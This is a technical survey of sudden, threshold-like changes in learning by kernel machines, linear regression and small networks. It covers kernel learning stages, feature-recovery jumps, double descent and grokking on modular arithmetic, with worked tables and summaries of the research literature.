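Efficient methods can have all-or-nothing thresholds of their own. *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Tensor PCA* (2020) cites evidence that message passing has such a threshold in sparse regression, and a proof that it has one in a version of sparse PCA. *It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) lists similar results for other problems, including group testing (finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples).

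In these problems the hidden answer is sparse: the share of measurements that are relevant shrinks toward zero as the total grows. If that share is fixed instead, the ideal learner's error can still drop abruptly, but it is already below its starting value before the drop and still above zero right after it.

Linear regression is one of the learning methods least like a deep network. Linear regression and the perceptron contradict the strong version of the claim more directly than PCA does, because their errors jump in the limit, whereas PCA's error only starts to fall.

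### Kernel regression learns in stages

The thresholds described so far arise when a single answer is hidden in random data. Kernel machines have a series of thresholds when they learn a smooth function of many inputs. Such a function can be split into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part that includes products of two inputs, a cubic part, and so on.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* which parts of a function a kernel machine can learn if its kernel is fixed and treats all directions alike. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. With well over d but well under d² examples, the machine can learn at most the linear part. Between d² and d³ it can also learn the quadratic part, and between d³ and d⁴ the cubic part. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method that penalises complicated solutions, achieves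 this limit.

The powers of d come from counting coefficients. With 100 inputs, the linear part of a function has 100 coefficients, the quadratic part about 5,000, and the cubic part about 170,000. A kernel that treats all directions alike can't favour some coefficients over others of the same degree, so it has to learn all of them together.

Whether these stages look like jumps depends heavily on the horizontal axis. As a rough illustration, suppose that a kernel machine has learned a share n/(n + M) of a part with M coefficients after n examples. This is how an estimate improves when each example adds the same amount of evidence. With 100 inputs, the shares are:

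| Examples | Linear part | Quadratic part | Cubic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 17% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 67% | 6% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 85% |

Every part in this table is learned gradually. Going from 10% to 90% of any part takes 81 times as many examples, however many inputs there are. But the stages get further apart as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs, the quadratic part has 50 times as many coefficients as the linear part, and with a million inputs it has 500,000 times as many.

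Theorists often state the amount of data as a power of d, which means the axis is log n / log d. On that axis, the rise from 10% to 90% takes up 0.95 of a unit with 100 inputs and 0.32 with a million, and it approaches a vertical step as d grows. On an axis of n/d², the quadratic part follows nearly the same gentle curve however large d is. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, recommend considering logarithmic axes because a linear one can hide small but real gains. For this question, though, a logarithmic axis can make gradual stages look sudden.

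Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover amounts of data close to d, d² or d³, so it doesn't describe the shape of the steps. It is good evidence that kernel machines learn in separate stages when there are very many inputs, but weak evidence that they improve suddenly. Ghorbani and colleagues also proved a version for the number of parameters, in which a model with N random, fixed hidden units and a trained output layer learns only the linear part if N is between d and d², and also learns the quadratic part if N is between d² and d³.

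Real data blur the stages further. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, predicted how the error of kernel machines falls with more data on three collections of images. In their approximation, how early the machine learns a part depends on its eigenvalue, which is

(a constant for the part's degree) × (the product of the variances of the directions involved),

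with a direction counted twice if the part contains its square. Images vary much more in some directions than in others. If one direction has a variance of 1 and another 0.001, and the constants are similar, the machine learns the square of the first long before it learns the second at all. Quadratic and linear parts then arrive mixed together, without a clean step at d².

Karkada and colleagues proved their approximation only for bell-curve data in two limiting cases, but it worked well on the images. They also found that, on an image task, neural networks that changed their internal representations learned the parts of the task in the order the theory predicts for a fixed kernel.

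Learners that don't use a fixed kernel can avoid the kernel thresholds. Suppose the right answer is the sign of the product of three particular inputs out of 100. There are 161,700 possible triples, and a wrong triple agrees with each label half the time, so a program that checked every triple would almost certainly identify the right one from 30 examples. Since the product is cubic, a fixed kernel would need on the order of d³ examples to make much progress, where d is the number of inputs, or about a million in this case.

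### Recovering a network's features one at a time

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculated what an ideal learner could recover if a neural network generated the data. The teacher network has d inputs and k hidden units, with k proportional to d. Each unit responds to one direction in the inputs, called a feature, and the teacher's output is a weighted sum of the units' responses plus noise. The learner knows everything except the features. It recovers feature i only if

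(n/d) · v² / (Δ + ε) > λ,

where v is the feature's weight in the teacher's output, Δ is the variance of the noise, ε is the learner's own remaining error, and λ is a constant that depends on the units' non-linear function. Whatever the learner hasn't yet worked out acts as extra noise. As data accumulate, the features cross the threshold in order of importance, and each one's overlap with the learner's estimate jumps from zero to a substantial value.

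The jump has a simple explanation. Nguyen and Barbier show that the best overlap q is the one that maximises

s · g(q) + q + ln(1 − q),

where s is the left-hand side of the inequality above and g(q) measures how much a partly correct feature helps with prediction. The last two terms are a cost for committing to a direction, close to −q²/2 when q is small. If the units' function has a linear part, g grows in proportion to q, which outweighs the cost immediately, and a single feature has no threshold. If the lowest part is quadratic, g grows as q². The gain outweighs the cost only once s is large enough, and the overlap then rises continuously from zero, as in PCA.

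If the lowest part is cubic, a slightly correct feature gains only q³, which is less than the cost when q is small enough. An overlap of zero is then best until s is large enough for a much larger overlap to do better. For a purely cubic function of standard size, this happens when s reaches about 1.46, and the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65.

In the full network, the linear part of the activation function doesn't help the learner tell the features apart, so Nguyen and Barbier's jumps require only that the quadratic part be zero. Functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, meet this condition. A single feature has no transition with ReLU, a function common in modern networks.

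If the weights v fall as a power law, the jumps add up to a scaling law, as in the theory of separate skills by Michaud and colleagues. For example, if the tenth feature has a tenth of the first one's weight, learning it takes roughly a hundred times as much data. The number of recovered features then grows as the square root of n, and the error falls as 1/√n. Once the learner has recovered every feature, the error falls faster, as 1/n. Michaud and colleagues assumed that a learner either has a skill or lacks it, whereas Nguyen and Barbier derive the separate jumps from the teacher's structure.

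Their derivation, which isn't a proof, isolates one feature, treats the combined effect of the others as Gaussian noise, and lets the network's size go to infinity. They checked it by simulating an ideal learner with 200 inputs and 100 features, and the overlaps and errors matched the predictions. But they started each simulation with the features that the theory predicts are recoverable set to the teacher's values. The simulations therefore test whether the learner would keep those features, and don't independently confirm how many it could find.

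Nguyen and Barbier also extended the calculation to teachers with two hidden layers. In this case, the learner recovers nothing until the number of examples is comparable to d times the width of the first layer. It then learns the first layer and the most important features of the second in a single jump.

The jumps occur in the ideal learner, so they set limits for every model class on this problem, but a trained network won't necessarily jump at the same points. Nguyen and Barbier trained ordinary networks with Adam, a standard training method, and found that the error followed the predicted power laws if the network had about as many hidden units as there were recoverable features. Wider networks did worse because they also fitted features that couldn't be recovered from the data. Even with plenty of data, the networks failed to recover the weakest features, about 5% of the total. The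 researchers suspect that Adam has a higher threshold for each feature than the ideal learner, but they couldn't rule out a fault in their training procedure.

A fixed kernel would probably do much worse on the same problem. Nguyen and Barbier trained some of their networks with d = 200 inputs on 40,000 examples, which is d². By Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem, a fixed kernel would need close to d³ examples, or 8 million, before it learned anything cubic, and a tanh teacher has no quadratic part that it could learn with fewer. The theorem is about very large d and may not be accurate at 200, but the gap is a factor of 200. Both learners face the same limits from the data, but the network can get much closer to them because it can adjust its features.

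## The point at which a model can just fit its data

Linear regression also has an interpolation threshold, the ratio of parameters to training examples at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. The threshold is one weight per example, because each example gives one equation for the weights to satisfy. Usually, no set of weights satisfies every equation when there are more examples than weights, and many sets do when there are more weights than examples.

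When many solutions fit, the program needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule is to take the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose a single example requires the weights a and b to satisfy 3a + b = 10. Putting all the weight on b gives a = 0 and b = 10, with a sum of squares of 100. The minimum-norm solution is a = 3 and b = 1, with a sum of squares of 10. It puts more weight on a because a's feature has the larger value, so each unit of weight there adds more to the output.

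### From guessing to perfect with one more example

Viering and Loog built an example in which this preference leads to a sudden jump in accuracy. The labels are +1 or −1. Of the 100 features, 99 are random noise with variance 1, and the last is the label divided by 100. A weight of 100 on the last feature and zero on the rest predicts every label exactly, but the squared weights sum to 10,000. The table gives median results for the minimum-norm classifier.

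| Training examples | Sum of squared weights | New examples classified correctly | Squared error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 90 | 9.6 | 50% | 11 |
| 99 | 210 | 50% | 210 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 0 |

With up to 99 examples, the noise features alone can reproduce all the training labels, with much smaller weights than the true solution has. The minimum-norm classifier therefore relies on noise and does no better than guessing on new examples. With 100 examples, there are as many equations as weights, so only the true solution fits.

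The jump cannot be predicted from accuracy. Squared error gets worse before the jump because fitting the labels with noise requires larger and larger weights.

The jump depends on the learning method, because 20 examples already contain enough information to find the answer. A decision tree needs a single feature that separates the two labels. With ten examples of each label, the chance that at least one of the 99 noise features separates them is only about 0.1%, so the tree would almost certainly choose the right feature.

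The jump also depends on dividing the label by 100. If the last feature equalled the label itself, the minimum-norm classifier would get about 63% right with 10 examples, 84% with 50 and 99.9% with 90.

Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, found a gentler transition at the same place. Their perceptron outputs the weighted sum itself, without a cut-off, so it is linear regression trained in small steps. It learns to imitate a teacher with N weights. If α is the number of examples per weight and training starts from zero, the final error, as a share of the starting error, is

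1 − α for α below 1, and 0 above it.

Each example reveals the teacher's weights along one new direction, so N examples cover all N directions. Here the error falls in a straight line because those weights are spread across all N directions. In Viering and Loog's example, everything useful lies in one direction, and the minimum-norm rule gives that direction almost no weight until the end.

Krogh and Hertz also calculated that training time is proportional to 1/(√α − 1)², which grows without limit as α approaches 1 from either side. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and it is typical of phase transitions. Just above α = 1, where perfect learning should first become possible, noise during training adds an error proportional to 1/(√α − 1), which makes learning very poor.

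### Why noise produces a peak

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied a version with noisy labels. It has d = 500 features of variance 1, true weights whose squares add up to 1, and label noise of variance σ² = 0.25. For n examples, standard formulas give the minimum-norm solution's average squared error on new examples:

σ² + (1 − n/d) + σ² · n/(d − n − 1) if n is below d − 1,

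σ² + σ² · d/(n − d − 1) if n is above d + 1.

The first σ² is the noise in the new labels, which no method can predict. The term 1 − n/d is Krogh and Hertz's error, which comes from the directions that the examples haven't covered. The last term in each formula is the error caused by fitting noise in the training labels, and it becomes very large when n is close to d.

| Training examples | Squared error, minimum-norm | Squared error, best penalty |
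|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 0.65 |
| 510 | 14.1 | 0.63 |
| 600 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The middle column shows double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold and falls again. Near the threshold, the error is more than ten times the 1.25 that always predicting zero would give. The last column shows no peak for ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared weights.

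The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. Suppose the training inputs vary by only 0.01 along some direction and the labels contain noise of about 0.5. Fitting that noise exactly can take a weight of 50. New inputs vary by about 1 along the same direction, so the predictions are wrong by about 50. Near the threshold, the data nearly always contain such a direction, and an exact fit has to use it. With many more examples than weights, the training inputs vary substantially in every direction. If there are instead many more weights than examples, a fit can spread over many features and keep every weight small.

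The same thing happens if the number of examples is fixed and the number of parameters grows. *Double Descent Demystified* (2023) describes the fitted curve near the threshold as full of "wiggles" that depend on the particular training data. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) gives an example past the threshold, a polynomial of degree 1,000 trained by gradient descent. It passed through every training point and still followed the true curve closely.

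### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Double descent was first seen in linear models. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments in 1989 by Vallet and colleagues, who fitted a linear classifier to artificial data by minimum-norm regression. In 1990, Manfred Opper and colleagues proved that, in particular settings and in the limit of infinite size, such a classifier improves on both sides of the threshold. In 2000, Robert Duin published similar curves for real data, plotted against the number of features.

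*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named the pattern and reported it in several model classes. Its clearest result is for random features, where a program passes each input through N fixed random functions and fits a linear model to the outputs. The paper counts this as a neural network, but it is a linear model by the test used here because training never adjusts the first layer.

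A classifier with N random features was trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Its test error peaked at N = 10,000, where it had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak. A kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many random features, did better than the classifier did with any finite number.

Belkin and colleagues also trained neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits. Each network has one output for each of the ten digits, so an exact fit has to satisfy 40,000 equations. The peak appeared at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. It was narrow enough to miss if the tested sizes were far apart. Small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so the researchers started each one from the trained weights of the next smaller network. Without this step the results were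 noisier, but the peak was still visible.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) extended the finding to modern deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one of the experiments, in which the researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, at many widths. They made 15% of the training labels wrong and trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Test error rose to a peak and then fell, both as networks got larger and as a single network trained for longer.

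Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues proposed that the threshold depends on the whole training procedure. They defined a procedure's "effective model complexity" as roughly the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, and the error peaks where this matches the number of training examples. More data can therefore make a model worse by moving it into the peak, and they found cases where a network did worse even with four times as many examples. This also happens in linear regression. In the table above, going from 250 to 490 examples multiplies the error by 14.

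Label noise affects deep networks much as it does linear regression. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), networks trained on 50,000 small photographs had a peak even without added noise. Making 10% or 20% of the labels wrong raised the peak and moved it to larger networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit. Whether a peak appears can also depend on how performance is measured. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports a clear peak in test loss on a collection of photographs with 100 categories, but none in the share of photographs classified wrongly.

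### Whether the non-neural curves join two different axes

Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in tree ensembles, but the way they increased the number of parameters casts doubt on that finding. They first grew a single decision tree, adding leaves (its final answers) until it fitted the training data. A tree can't usefully grow beyond that point, so they added more trees and averaged their predictions. For boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, they increased the number of trees until the fit was nearly exact and then averaged several boosted models.

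Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated these experiments and varied one quantity at a time. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves to each, error fell and then levelled off or rose. Adding trees with the number of leaves per tree fixed only reduced error. A second descent appeared only where the experimenter switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved the peak or removed it. This is a convincing objection to the original tree results. According to Curth and colleagues, *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests* (2021) argues that the average number of leaves per tree measures a forest's complexity better than the total, and adding trees does not change that average.

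Curth and colleagues extend the argument to linear regression. They prove that once there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm fit is the same as a two-step procedure. The first step combines the original features into n new features, where n is the number of examples, without using the labels. The second step fits a weight to each new feature. Adding more original features improves the new ones but doesn't increase the number of fitted weights. By changing how many new features the second step used, the researchers could move the peak, remove it or create several.

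They also measured the effective number of parameters that each model uses on new inputs. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels,

prediction = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ,

and the measure is n times the average of s₁² + … + sₙ² over new inputs. For a method that averages the k nearest neighbours, each of those neighbours has a weight of 1/k, so the measure is n/k. When the researchers plotted error against this quantity, the curves for trees, boosting and linear regression all became ordinary U-shapes.

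This argument is weaker against linear regression than against trees. Someone who adds features or examples to a minimum-norm regression uses the same procedure throughout, and the error still peaks. Curth and colleagues explain why the error turns at that point, but the threshold still appears when error is plotted against the number of parameters or examples. They left open whether deep networks also combine two kinds of complexity, so their result doesn't establish that double descent is real in neural networks and an illusion elsewhere.

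A newer study answers the objection for boosting. Kanoh (2026), in *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, varied only the number of cut-off values that trees could use in their questions, such as whether a district's average income exceeds some amount. Error peaked at an intermediate number in three widely used boosting programs. With 1,000 examples, eight features and trees that ask at most two questions in a row, M cut-offs allow roughly

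1 + M + 28 · (M/8)²

independent patterns. This number passes 1,000 at M = 47, and the peak appeared close to there. As the formula predicts, deeper trees peaked with fewer cut-offs and larger training sets with more.

Kanoh then tested 18 data sets with one of the programs at close to its default settings. The typical error rose by a median of 0.40 standard deviations of the quantity being predicted, and later fell by 0.46. However, these models trained for up to a million rounds, and the peak was absent early in training. Also, most users would think of the number of cut-offs as a setting, not as the model's size. A random forest, which averages separately grown trees, improved steadily as the number of cut-offs increased.

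### Removing the peak

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved that ridge regression with the best penalty never gets worse with more examples in the 500-feature problem, or in any other where the features are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. They proved a similar result for increasing model size. In experiments, a well-chosen penalty also removed the error peak in random-feature models and largely removed it in image-recognition networks. The guarantee doesn't extend to all data. In an artificial counterexample with two features, the error with the best penalty rose slightly, from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two.

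Penalties probably help explain why the peak went largely unnoticed for so long. Belkin and colleagues point out that statisticians almost always regularise flexible models in some way, and that people who train neural networks usually stop once test error no longer improves. Both practices can hide the peak. But Viering and Loog note that choosing the penalty takes care, because the classifier's performance is very sensitive to it.

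Support vector machines often have no peak even without this kind of tuning. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap. According to Loog and colleagues, it improved steadily in Duin's experiments where the minimum-norm classifier peaked, and calculations for a closely related perceptron gave the same result. This is probably because a support vector machine only has to put each example on the correct side of the gap, while least squares has to match every label exactly. How a method measures its errors can therefore matter more than its model class. Viering and Loog cite work showing that a squared version of the support vector machine's loss can still produce a peak.

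### Whether a peak is the kind of change that matters

A peak in error counts as a threshold change. In the 500-feature problem, going from 510 to 600 examples cuts the error by about 90%. This happens in linear regression, so it contradicts the strong version of the claim.

But double descent doesn't closely resemble the sudden gains that prompted the claim. Those gains were new abilities, whereas a model that crosses the interpolation threshold mostly recovers accuracy it lost as it approached the threshold. The 500-feature regression, for example, is less accurate with 600 examples than with 250. Double descent also probably doesn't explain GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. Even the largest version had far fewer parameters than training tokens, of which there were roughly 300 billion, so it was probably far from fitting its training text exactly.

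Viering and Loog's 100-feature classifier is a closer match, because one more example takes it from guessing to perfect accuracy. It is good evidence against the strong version, but the jump disappears if the classifier adds a penalty equal to the sum of its squared weights. Accuracy then rises slowly and over far more data, from about 61% with 1,000 examples to 80% with 2,000 and nearly 100% with 5,000.

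## Grokking with and without a neural network

In grokking, a model's accuracy on new examples rises long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues reported this in small Transformers in *Grokking* (2022). Researchers have since looked for it in kernel machines and linear models, and these studies are among the most direct tests of whether a sudden change requires a neural network.

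### A table with missing entries

The usual task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and each answer is the remainder after division by 97, so the addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Researchers train a model on some of the entries and test it on the others. The model receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

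In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a Transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half improved little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. The loss on the held-out half rose from about the 100th step to about the 100,000th before it began to fall again, so the common practice of stopping when test loss no longer improves would have ended the run far too early.

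Test accuracy typically rose long after training accuracy when the training set was barely large enough for the network to learn the rule in the time allowed. With more data, the two rose closer together. The network never learned one complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### The algorithm one network learned

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer Transformer does addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the addition table, and it grokked after about 10,000 passes through the data.

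The network turns each number into an angle, as a clock does. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb).

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). Adding whole turns to an angle doesn't change its cosine, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right remainder.

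With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except these five frequencies from the network's output, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss significantly.

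Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. They calculated how well each copy would do using only the five frequencies the final network used, and how much worse it would do on the training problems without those frequencies.

| Passes through the data | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | The network memorises the training problems and makes no use of the five frequencies |
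| 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | The network relies more and more on the five frequencies |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | falls suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had built most of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last stage to weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. The algorithm needs smaller weights than memorised answers do, so the penalty favours it. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, but the noise from training on small random batches may have been a milder substitute, since it can also help a network generalise.

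These measurements can't forecast grokking, because the researchers had to know which five frequencies the finished network would use, and they say they have no theory of when the drop will come. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting where this kind of progress measure has worked most completely, but researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism.

### A kernel machine that revises its kernel

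In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Neil Mallinar and colleagues test a method with no neural network on the same task. They write each problem as a list of zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking the first number and another marking the second. With a modulus of 3, the problem 1 + 2 becomes 0 1 0 0 0 1. With a modulus of 61, the list has 122 entries, and the method produces 61 outputs, one for each possible answer.

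An ordinary kernel machine does badly with this input. A simple kernel counts how many numbers two problems share in the same position and squares the count. It gives 3 + 5 and 3 + 9 a similarity of 1, while 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 get a similarity of 0 even though they have the same answer. Worse, each answer appears exactly once in every row and column of the table, so a training problem that matches a new problem in just one position never has the same answer. In a talk on the work, Mallinar reported that standard kernel machines don't generalise on this task at all.

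The Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM, starts with such a kernel and revises it:

1. It fits a kernel machine to the training problems. The similarity between problems x and x′ is (xᵀMx′)², where M is a table of numbers that says how much each pair of inputs counts. At the start, M gives every input equal weight and links none of them. The fit is an exact solution of a set of equations, so the machine reproduces every training answer.
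2. At each training problem, it calculates the gradient of each output, which is how much that output would change if each input changed slightly. It multiplies every entry of a gradient by every other entry, which gives a 122-by-122 table called an outer product. It adds these tables up over the outputs and averages them over the training problems.
3. It takes the matrix square root of the average and uses the result as the new M. This is equivalent to transforming the inputs so that directions that affected the predictions stretch and the others shrink.
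4. It returns to the first step with the new M.

An example with two inputs shows what the average measures. If the output is 3 times the first input, the gradient is (3, 0) everywhere. The only non-zero entry in its outer product belongs to the first input, so the next kernel does not depend on the second. If the output is the sum of the inputs, the gradient is (1, 1), all four entries equal 1, and the next kernel depends only on the sum.

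The RFM has no hidden layers. It uses gradients to measure how its output depends on its inputs, not to adjust weights by gradient descent, the usual way to train a network.

### Eight flat iterations

With a modulus of 61, the RFM had zero training loss and 100% training accuracy at every iteration, because it solves the equations exactly each time. For about the first eight iterations, accuracy on new problems stayed near zero and the loss on them barely changed. Then both improved sharply, and accuracy reached 100%. The same happened for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

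Loss is a continuous score, so a harsh scoring rule doesn't explain this jump, although it could explain those in the language models that Schaeffer and colleagues discussed. Mallinar and colleagues also checked whether averaging over 61 outputs had hidden a steady improvement in the correct one, but the loss on that output stayed flat and then fell at the same time as the total.

The features did change steadily. In the finished machine, part of M has a pattern of diagonal stripes, and the researchers measured how uneven each stripe was at every iteration. The unevenness fell almost in a straight line over the first ten iterations. The similarity between the current M and the final one also rose steadily, but this measure is less informative because it has to reach its maximum by the end.

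Both measures, like those of Nanda and colleagues, depend on hindsight. Someone who stopped the RFM after seven iterations would have had no obvious reason to expect a change in the eighth or ninth.

A neural network with one hidden layer behaved much the same way on the same problems. It developed similar stripes, which became more regular for 5 to 10 passes through the data while the test loss stayed high. When the researchers trained an RFM on two kinds of arithmetic at once, its accuracy on each jumped at a different iteration, much as separate skills appear at different times in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

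### Why stripes solve addition

The stripes form a circulant block, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. The block links the values of the first number to those of the second. Here is an example for a modulus of 3, with values chosen for illustration.

| | Second number 0 | Second number 1 | Second number 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| First number 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
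| First number 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

To compare the problems a + b and c + d, the kernel adds the entry for a and d to the entry for c and b and squares the sum. (This example leaves out the kernel's comparisons of a with c and b with d.) For 1 + 2 and 0 + 0, which both equal 0 on this clock, the entries are −1 and −1, so the similarity is 4. For 1 + 2 and 0 + 1, which have different answers, the entries are 1 and −1, so the similarity is 0.

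This works because each entry depends only on the column number minus the row number. The two entries therefore depend on d − a and b − c, which are equal exactly when a + b = c + d. When two problems have the same answer, the sum is always an entry added to itself, and squaring it gives a higher similarity on average. Over all the pairs of problems in this example, the average similarity is 2.7 when the answers match and 0.7 when they differ, whereas the original kernel couldn't detect matching answers at all.

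In multiplication with a modulus of 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so each non-zero number corresponds to an exponent, and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. The RFM's table for multiplication looks patternless until its rows and columns are put in order of these exponents, which makes the stripes appear. Mallinar and colleagues could find the stripes because this mathematics is well known. Features learned for other tasks might have an equally simple structure that nobody knows how to look for.

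To test whether the stripes were enough, the researchers filled a circulant block with random numbers, used it to transform the inputs, and trained an ordinary kernel machine whose kernel stayed fixed. It generalised, and did better than the RFM that had to learn its own stripes. The same transformation also helped neural networks. Trained on 17.5% of the table, networks given the transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, with little delay, while networks given the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

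Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant blocks carries out the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a Transformer. The theorem assumes that the blocks are supplied in advance, with a separate one for each output, and that the machine is trained on the whole table. It therefore does not prove that the RFM learns such features, although *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) credits Mallinar and colleagues with that proof. The evidence that the RFM learns the stripes without help comes from experiments, which are enough to show that grokking on this task requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

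### When one fewer example helps

The random split between training and test problems is essential. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained an RFM on every addition problem modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, such as 4 + 4. The RFM got none of the doubles right, even though it had trained on over 98% of the addition table. They then moved randomly chosen training problems to the test set.

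| Kernel | Training problems removed | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| Gaussian | 1 | 98% |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0% |
| Quadratic | 100 | 62% |
| Quadratic | 200 | 91% |

Symmetry explains this. Without the doubles, the training set consists entirely of mirror pairs such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and the machine learns only that swapping the numbers leaves the answer unchanged. That rule can't help with a double, because swapping its numbers gives the same problem again. Removing one problem at random leaves its partner unpaired, which breaks the symmetry. When the researchers removed problems in mirror pairs instead, accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many they removed.

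Researchers tested the explanation by starting an RFM with features that encoded only the swap and training it on a random half of the table for modulus 29. If the explanation was right, the RFM would solve a new problem only if its mirror image was in the training set. This prediction matched the RFM's successes and failures exactly.

Addition has other symmetries of this kind, and every problem is its own mirror image under exactly one of them, so an RFM trained on all but one entry of the table gets that entry wrong. The amount of data therefore predicts success poorly here unless the examples are a random sample. Tomàs and colleagues note that most data sets have no such symmetry, and that a different kernel or different starting features can avoid this failure.

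### What a fixed kernel cannot do

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that if a kernel machine's kernel is chosen before seeing the data and is unaffected by renaming the numbers, the machine needs at least some constant fraction of the whole table as training examples, however large the modulus. With fewer examples, its average squared error is at least half of what it would get by always answering zero.

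Renaming the numbers turns the addition table into a vast number of scrambled tables. A kernel that treats all numbers alike learns the true table exactly as well as each scrambled one, so it must learn all of them well or none. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that fixed kernels learn smooth functions in stages, and those functions are much easier for a kernel to learn.

For a modulus of p, the table has p² entries. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can generalise from roughly p^(5/3) of them if it separates right answers from wrong ones by a wide margin without large weights. That is a fraction of about p^(−1/3) of the table, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the fraction halves each time the modulus grows eightfold. They also proved that such networks exist, and in their experiments training with light regularisation produced networks that generalised.

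The theorem concerns squared error, and a machine with a large squared error can still rank the right answer first, so a similar limit on accuracy remains unproved. The theorem also doesn't cover a kernel that depends on the data, like the RFM's, or one that encodes the order of the numbers. The random stripes encode that order, which is why a fixed kernel can succeed with them.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that networks grok because they behave like a fixed kernel machine at first and learn features only later. In their experiments, the network's implicit kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training problems, and then changed a great deal. Starting from smaller weights forces a network to learn features before it can fit the data, and this shortened the delay before the network generalized and could remove it.

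Mallinar and colleagues disagree that this explains grokking in general, since the RFM's features improve from the beginning. They found that neural networks' features do too, by most of their measures. But the two groups measured different things, so their observations of networks may be compatible. A small early change in the right direction could make the stripes more regular while barely changing the implicit kernel. The RFM is a bigger problem for explanations that rely on the size of a network's weights, because it has no network weights to shrink.

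### Delays in Gaussian processes and linear models

Two studies from 2023 found grokking in methods that learn even less about their inputs. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui used Gaussian processes, which are kernel machines that also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. One task was to tell whether an odd number of three bits were 1 when the input also included 37 irrelevant random numbers. Accuracy on new examples rose well after accuracy on the training examples did. The kernel wasn't completely fixed, because training adjusted its strength and its length scale, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

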